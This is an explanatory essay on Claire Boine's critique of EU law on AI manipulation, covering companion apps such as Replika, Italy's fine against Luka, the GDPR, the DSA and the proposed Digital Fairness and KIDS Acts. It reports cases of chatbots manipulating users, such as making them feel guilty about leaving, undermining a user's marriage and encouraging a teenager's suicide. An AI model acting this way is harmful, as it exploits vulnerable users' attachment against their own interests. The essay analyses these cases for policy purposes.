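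The Commission now partly shares Boine's view of consumers. In a 2024 review of consumer law (its "fitness check"), it found a growing gap between the behaviour the law expects of consumers and what they face online, and concluded that the rules on average and vulnerable consumers might need clarifying or amending. It is now preparing a Digital Fairness Act.

### When leaving becomes expensive

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in June 2026, Boine discussed how companion apps' free-to-start business models foster dependency and expose intimate data, and where EU and US law fall short. Boine explained the problem with these business models more fully in August, in Clearer Thinking's *Our relationship to chatbots (with Claire Boine)* (2026).

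Many companion apps are free to download, so the company has to make money from users later. At first a user can stop easily, but once they are attached, stopping is painful. Because they are attached to a particular character, they also can't switch to a competitor the way a smoker can switch brands when one triples its prices. Economists call harm that buyers cause themselves without foreseeing it an *internality*.

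Consumer law mostly covers cases where somebody misled or pressured a person into a particular decision, but a user may understand a companion app well enough when downloading it and still be unable to leave a year later. Boine suggested banning addictive design, making users opt in to their contracts again, and preventing companies from changing the terms once people are hooked. Consumer law could do little about another harm that Boine suspects, with less certainty: a companion would be bad for people even without a company exploiting them, because it mirrors its user and gives them little chance to grow.

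The UCPD also covers only commercial practices, so it doesn't protect voters from manipulation by a political campaign. Even a commercial practice is covered only if it affects behaviour connected with a purchase or contract. When John told Replika that his wife was uncomfortable with his romantic chats, the chatbot replied that it was surprising she valued monogamy. Such a remark could damage a marriage without affecting any purchase or contract.

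The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 may help people injured by an AI companion. It makes the producer of a defective product liable even without fault, covers medically recognised psychological damage, and overrides disclaimers in the user agreement. But it only compensates people after they are harmed, and it doesn't cover a friendship that ended or money spent on virtual gifts.

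### Data law

Boine expects much less from the GDPR. Its principle of data minimisation allows companies to collect only the data they need for their purpose, and purpose limitation restricts how they can use the data afterwards. Boine argues that intimate conversation is the purpose of a companion chatbot, so neither principle rules out much. A chatbot can also seem to confide in its users so that they reveal more about themselves.

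Consent doesn't protect users much either, since hardly anyone reads privacy policies. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that consent is defective when people don't know what they are agreeing to, when refusing would mean a serious loss, or when they cannot legally consent. Users who must accept new terms or lose a companion they love face such a loss. They have a right to have their data erased, but Boine points out that they must give up the service to exercise that right.

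Boine considers impact assessments the most relevant part of the GDPR. A company must assess the risks before it processes data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. Official guidelines list nine warning signs, and Boine argues that AI companions show at least three: highly personal data, vulnerable users and new technology. Yet Boine found no public evidence of an assessment by Character.AI, Anima or CHAI, and concludes that most companion companies haven't made one.

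That doesn't follow, because the GDPR does not require companies to publish their assessments. Luka had one, which it gave to the Italian data protection authority on request. Boine's better objection is that the company assesses itself, so a poor assessment can go unnoticed unless an authority investigates.

Boine also underestimates purpose limitation. Luka told the Italian authority that it used chats both to produce replies and to improve its language model. To improve the model, it took snippets of conversation along with users' reactions to them, such as "love" or "meaningless", and said that it removed anything identifying. A company can run a companion chatbot without training a model on its users' reactions, so the GDPR could restrict that training without stopping the service. Such training matters for manipulation because it is one way a chatbot could learn what keeps people attached.

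Some of the dangers are ordinary privacy problems. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes small companion sites, many run by one person, with weak age checks and private chats that the developers can read. Users banned from stricter platforms are moving to them. The GDPR applies to these sites too, but authorities would struggle to inspect them all.

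### Italy against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has shown how far the GDPR can go. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked its app, Replika, there. In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not shut out those who said they were children. Luka said the service was for adults, but its privacy policy ruled out only children under 13. The policy was in English only, didn't give a legal basis for each use of data, and didn't distinguish between using data for chatting and using it to develop the model.

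In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the block if Luka met six conditions, including a clearer privacy policy, age checks, and a way to report inappropriate replies. Luka said the following month that it had complied. It failed to respond when the Garante later opened penalty proceedings.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to correct the remaining faults. In a press release of 19 May 2025, the Garante said that Replika's age checks were still deficient and that it had opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model. It also noted that an appeal against the decision was pending.

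Boine regards the case as a step in the right direction that also shows the GDPR's limits. The Garante could demand age checks, but it could not deal with misleading promises of therapy. In July 2025, Replika's page in the Italian Google Play store still carried a quotation that described using the app as therapeutic. Blocking an app can also hurt people who depend on it. Boine warns that suddenly losing a companion could traumatise the most vulnerable users, and this applies whether a company or an authority causes the loss.

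The fine may be overturned on appeal. In March 2026 the Court of Rome overturned the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision fining OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. The court based its ruling almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. Luka has also raised a procedural objection, saying that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge, but the Garante found no evidence of one.

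An authority can get a company to change its product even without a lasting fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a training opt-out within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Luka also made changes while its app was blocked. Boine is right that these measures don't stop a chatbot from manipulating the adults who use it, but keeping children off such an app prevents some of the worst cases.

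### Platforms and political advertising

Article 25 of the DSA bans online platforms from using manipulative interfaces. One of its examples is making a service harder to cancel than to join, which is close to what Replika did to John. But the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public. A one-on-one chatbot app generally doesn't do that. Article 25 also excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers.

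Other articles require transparency. Under Article 26, platforms must label advertisements, name who paid for them and explain the main reasons a user is seeing them. Under Article 27, they must explain how they choose what to recommend. Boine objects that a platform can comply by publishing information that means little to anyone, and that even useful information doesn't always protect people.

Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess serious risks, including deliberate manipulation of their service. Boine reads this as aimed at outsiders who abuse a platform, not at the platform itself. That reading is too narrow because the article also covers risks from the design of the service, such as harm to users' mental well-being, so a very large social network has to examine its own feed.

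An EU regulation on political advertising, adopted in 2024, has applied since October 2025. Online political advertisers may use personal data to target people only if they collected the data from those people and obtained their separate consent. They may not build profiles from sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions. According to the preamble, this ban also covers profiles that reveal such facts indirectly through other data.

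Boine illustrates the problem of indirect data with a case from April 2022, when the French presidential candidate Éric Zemmour sent thousands of people a text message linking to a page addressed to French citizens of Jewish faith. Zemmour argued that the data broker's list was of people interested in antisemitism, not of Jews. Boine treats this as a loophole that the new regulation closes. The GDPR may have closed much of it already, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly.

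The regulation also creates a public archive, which keeps online political advertisements for seven years. The archive could counter Boine's Babel technique better than the consent rules, because journalists and opponents could compare what a campaign told different groups.

Neither measure covers a chatbot that argues politics with voters. The archive contains advertisements, not private conversations. The consent rules restrict the use of personal data, but experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot hardly needs such data to persuade.

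## What would Boine put in place of the current ban, and would it work?

Boine defines manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves", where using someone means exploiting them to reach a goal. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued that people must never treat others merely as means, but always as ends as well. The word "merely" is needed because a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home without wronging the driver. Boine keeps this qualification, so a company that also treats a person as an end is not using them under this definition.

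Boine connects the definition to EU law through human dignity, which Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The definition also draws partly on Sunstein, who describes manipulation as a kind of theft. In Boine's version, the manipulator profits by stealing someone's chance to make a different decision. Boine also quotes the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson, who wrote that manipulators treat people as "tools and fools".

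Boine suggests checking whether the company has a financial interest in what the person does, because any marketer can claim to treat customers as ends in themselves. This is only a rough guide, since a dentist also makes money from treating a toothache.

"Against themselves" has two senses. The first is "against their own interests", as when an AI system talks someone into expensive upgrades they don't need. Boine follows the philosopher Anne Barnhill on this sense. Barnhill says that manipulation makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be, typically in ways that don't serve them. The second sense is a split within the person between what they know and what they don't. A company might work out that someone is neurotic and secretly use this to push them into a purchase. It could also exploit a bias the person doesn't know they have, even one that all humans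 share.

Influence can be manipulative in one sense but not the other. A health service might secretly use a smoker's anxious temperament to get them to quit, which is good for the smoker. A salesperson might openly pester a customer into a bad purchase. Boine doesn't say whether manipulation requires both senses or just one, and the proposed ban uses only the second.

### The proposed ban

Boine would ban an AI system if three things are true:

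1. It uses "techniques or information beyond a person's knowledge".
2. These are likely to lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. The decision is in the interest of one of the system's operators.

The first element replaces "subliminal" and covers all four knowledge asymmetries. Boine expects judges to find it much easier to establish whether someone knew something than whether they perceived it consciously. That is plausible for one person, but a system may have millions of users who know different things. An authority would have to ask what a typical user knows, which brings back something like the average-consumer standard.

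The second element comes from the UCPD, so courts already have experience with it. The word "likely" would also let an authority act before anyone had made a different decision, whereas Article 5(1)(a) seems to require that someone has already made one.

The third element is a practical way to check whose goals a system serves. Boine would include goals the system acquires by itself while pursuing the operator's goals. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep conversations going, and the chatbot learns to make users feel guilty about leaving. The company could not defend itself by saying it never wanted anyone to feel guilty. This rule avoids the dispute over "purposefully", and it fits Boine's later comment to Clearer Thinking that people should focus on an AI system's consequences rather than its makers' intent. But the rule appears only in Boine's explanation, so lawmakers would need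 to write it into the ban.

Boine leaves out the word "manipulation" because legal scholars can't agree on what it means, and courts would face the same disagreement. Boine also drops the requirement of harm, mainly because manipulation violates a person's dignity and is therefore a harm in itself. Another reason is practical. The OECD has found that the harm from dark patterns is often very difficult or impossible to measure, and the Commission accepts that constant small manipulations can erode consumers' trust even if no single one does serious damage.

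The practical reason is the more convincing one. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, the Commission estimates that its latest consumer law proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The estimate covers much more than AI, but it shows how losses too small for any authority to call significant for one person can add up to a very large total.

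### Two campaigns for the same women

Boine's main example is a company that uses AI to advertise beauty products to women when they feel most insecure. Suppose a system infers from a woman's phone use that she feels bad about her looks and immediately shows her an ad for a €40 face cream, which she buys.

The company would probably not break Article 5(1)(a). The woman saw the advertisement but didn't know why it appeared at that moment, so an authority might call the technique subliminal or manipulative. It might also find that the timing impaired her decision. But one jar of face cream is not significant harm. The case against the company would be stronger if months of such advertising had left her in debt or made her ill. Boine's ban would apply even without such harm, because the company used an inference she didn't know about, the timing was likely to change her decision, and the company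 profited.

Suppose a public health agency uses the same system to show her an advertisement promoting a positive body image, and she cancels an order for diet pills. Article 5(1)(a) allows this because the advertisement does no harm. Boine also wants to allow it, since the campaign's goal is the woman's own wellbeing. Yet the agency used hidden information and changed her decision, so the first two elements of Boine's ban are met.

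Whether the campaign would be allowed then depends on what "interest" means. The agency wants women to make this kind of decision, so in ordinary language the campaign's success is in its interest. The campaign would be allowed only if "interest" means financial or other private gain. Even then, the advertising company that supplies the AI system is also an operator, and it may earn money each time a woman clicks. A soap manufacturer that promotes positive body image to sell soap would be harder still to classify. Boine admits that the lines can be blurry, but a law with large fines would have to draw them.

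The beauty advertisement may also be illegal already. In its 2021 guidance on the UCPD, the Commission described a trader who learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and targets them with emotional advertising. It treated this as potentially manipulative and unfair, and the UCPD doesn't require significant harm. Boine's ban would therefore change less for shops than for organisations outside consumer law, such as political campaigns.

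### Ordinary advertising

Without a harm requirement, the ban could outlaw a lot of advertising that hardly anyone objects to. Suppose an AI system infers from someone's searches that they have taken up running, and a shop uses this to show them an advertisement for running shoes. Without knowing about the inference, they buy shoes they would not otherwise have bought, and the shop profits. The French bakery's scent, which Boine considers benign, would also be illegal if an AI system controlled it.

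Boine doesn't address this problem, but a court could narrow the ban by asking whether the person would have decided differently *if they had known* what the company was doing. The runner would probably still buy the shoes, but the woman might not buy the cream if she knew the company had waited until she felt bad about herself. Under this test, a company breaks the law only if its secrecy changed the person's decision, which also fits the comparison with theft. Companies already test different versions of their advertisements on consumers, so a regulator could ask them to test one that discloses the targeting.

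Alternatively, lawmakers could bring back the leaked 2021 draft's condition that the person suffers some detriment, however small. This would exempt the shoe shop from the ban, but not a shop that uses a false countdown to sell someone an unwanted kettle. Boine would have to accept some measurement of harm, though €40 wasted on a kettle is easy to measure.

The breadth of the proposed ban is a more serious problem in politics, where it would restrict speech. It would protect misled voters, whom the harm condition in Article 5(1)(a) often leaves unprotected. But a party that used AI to decide which households get its leaflet on pensions might also break the ban, because the recipients don't know how the party chose them. Asking what they would have done with full knowledge helps here as well, since few pensioners would change their vote on learning that they got the leaflet because they are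 pensioners.

### Influence that survives disclosure

A company could try to avoid the proposed ban by telling users what it knows about them and how it plans to influence them, because the technique would then no longer be beyond their knowledge. In practice, the ban might become another disclosure rule. This is a problem for Boine because she criticises the Commission for relying on transparency and cites evidence that dark patterns work even on users who notice them.

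Courts could prevent the easiest evasion, a sentence in a privacy policy, by requiring that people actually know about the influence. But some kinds of influence work even on people who understand them. Boine told Clearer Thinking that, according to people who work on social robots in Japan, some companies there lend robots to customers, knowing the customers will get too attached to return them. Some customers then take out loans to keep the robot, Boine said. A customer who understood this plan from the start might still end up in debt.

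The AI Act's preamble also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, which Boine's ban does not. Boine could cover such influence by adding it as an alternative to the first element of her ban. Judges would then have to decide what a person could have resisted, which is harder than deciding what they knew. For attachment, rules against specific designs would probably work better.

### Manipulation for someone else's benefit

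The third element excludes manipulation that doesn't benefit any operator of the system. Boine accepts this gap because operators rarely manipulate people without benefiting from it. The gap is also smaller than it looks, since a party or government that deploys an AI system for its own propaganda is itself an operator.

A harder case is a developer who adjusts a free chatbot to favour a political party and gets nothing in return. If "interest" means financial gain, the ban spares the health agency but also misses this developer. If it means any goal, the ban covers both. Lawmakers could instead ask whether the decision was bad for the person, but courts would then have to judge what is good for people, including how they should vote. The operator's interest is easier to check, which is a good reason to keep that test despite the gap.

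Some of the worst cases benefit nobody. Boine told Clearer Thinking about a teenager who killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot he was in love with told him they would meet in the afterlife. Boine said it is obviously not in the company's interest for its chatbots to encourage suicide. The rule about acquired goals might apply if the chatbot had learned to say such things to keep users attached, but this would be hard to prove. Safety requirements and product liability suit these cases better because they don't depend on who benefited.

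### Clearer definitions or safer companions?

A more modest remedy would be to keep Article 5 and define its terms, as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman proposed in 2023. Companies would have a better idea of what the law forbids. But a clearer definition of "manipulative" would not bring the face cream case under the ban, because that case does not meet the article's harm requirement.

Another option is to regulate how companies design AI companions. The Commission proposed this for minors in the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, which Roeingh (2026) examines in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, these systems could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety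 requires it. Providers would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards.

These duties avoid several weaknesses of Boine's ban. An authority would not need to show that the company hid anything, that a child made a different decision or that anyone profited. The rules could also apply to harm that builds up slowly. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to depend on the companion.

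It is hard to say when attachment becomes dependency, however, since comforting a lonely teenager is part of what makes a companion useful. Memory is also a problem because it deepens attachment, but a chatbot that keeps no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from the evening before may miss a warning, hence the safety exception. Roeingh adds that the relevant article doesn't expressly cover model training, though training can make a chatbot agreeable and seemingly caring. Boine's rule about acquired goals would help there.

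The KIDS Act would also not protect adults, and it would exempt very small companies from monitoring their systems after release, even though some companion sites have only one developer. Despite these gaps, design duties are a better remedy for dependency than Boine's ban, which is better suited to hidden targeting, and the EU could adopt both.

### The Digital Fairness Act

Boine hoped the Digital Fairness Act would fill some of the gaps in EU law. The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and Council had not taken positions by the next day (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Act was still a proposal on 1 December, when Fernandes and Palumbo noted in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative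 provisions.

The Act would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would forbid any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA's similar rule covers only online platforms, but Article 10 could also apply to a one-on-one chatbot app like Replika. The Commission could investigate some large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

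The proposal also blacklists ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Companies could not defend using these designs by disclosing them. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) had argued in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement. Their policy brief for the DSA Observatory (2026) called for a blacklist that would include addictive designs too.

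The Commission was more cautious about features such as autoplay, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions. Under Article 17, companies would mostly just have to let users switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to switch them off by default, but rejected this partly to avoid disrupting the companies' business models. Among people who said in the Commission's consultation that the EU should act on addictive design, 58% wanted users to have to opt in.

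An off switch is much weaker than the ban on addictive design that Boine has suggested. It would let Anima users turn off the rewards for long runs of messages, but people already attached to a companion are the least likely to use it. But the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An authority could therefore act against an app that pressures users to stay, even if they buy nothing.

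Boine's main doubt was whether the Commission would extend the idea of vulnerability to ordinary adults. Boine could not tell from the Commission's July 2025 call for evidence, which listed the targeting of consumers' vulnerabilities among the problems to solve but then named the protection of minors as a key priority.

The proposal goes only part of the way. It would count people as vulnerable because of disability, age, credulity or a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair their judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough".

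Deep attachment to a chatbot might count as such a circumstance, which would help with one of Boine's concerns about healthy adults. But a woman who feels insecure on a Monday morning would probably not qualify. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which would have suited her case well. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal's article on personalised advertising covers only minors and sensitive data. She would have to rely on the general rules against unfair practices.

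### Boine's other reforms

In a dissertation that predates the proposal, Boine recommends that EU law treat everyone who uses digital technology as potentially vulnerable and set special rules for AI companions under the Digital Fairness Act. The KIDS Act would create similar rules, but only for minors.

Boine also wants regulators to regularly assess whole AI systems in use, instead of testing the underlying models in isolation. A companion's behaviour depends on its conversations with a particular user, so a test before release can miss much of it. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its June 2026 interview includes a related argument that AI policy should distinguish technical alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers intend, from incentives and social harms. If a company makes money from attachment, a chatbot that gets users attached may be doing what the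 company intended.

A better ban would still need enforcement. Boine points out that nobody outside the company has to check a chatbot before release, so a manipulative one can stay on the market until an authority notices it. Even then, the company may be slow to comply. In April 2025 the Garante gave Luka 30 days to publish its privacy policy in Italian, but Boine found that Luka had still not done so at the end of July.

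In 2025 Boine thought it might be too late to amend the AI Act's bans, and offered the analysis partly as a lesson for countries such as the United States and Canada. Lawmakers have since reopened Article 5 to add the two bans on sexual material, so a further amendment is at least possible.

Boine's last reform would change how the EU makes laws. Before proposing a major law, the Commission assesses its likely effects. Boine would add a "Critical Assumptions Analysis", in which officials list what must be true for the law to work, examine the evidence and plan how to check these assumptions once the law is in force. For the AI Act, officials would have had to defend the claim that transparency and consent guarantee people's free choice. The analysis would cost little and might have exposed the problem early. But the Commission would be examining its own assumptions, much as AI companion companies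 assess their own risks under the GDPR, and Boine doesn't say who would check the analysis.
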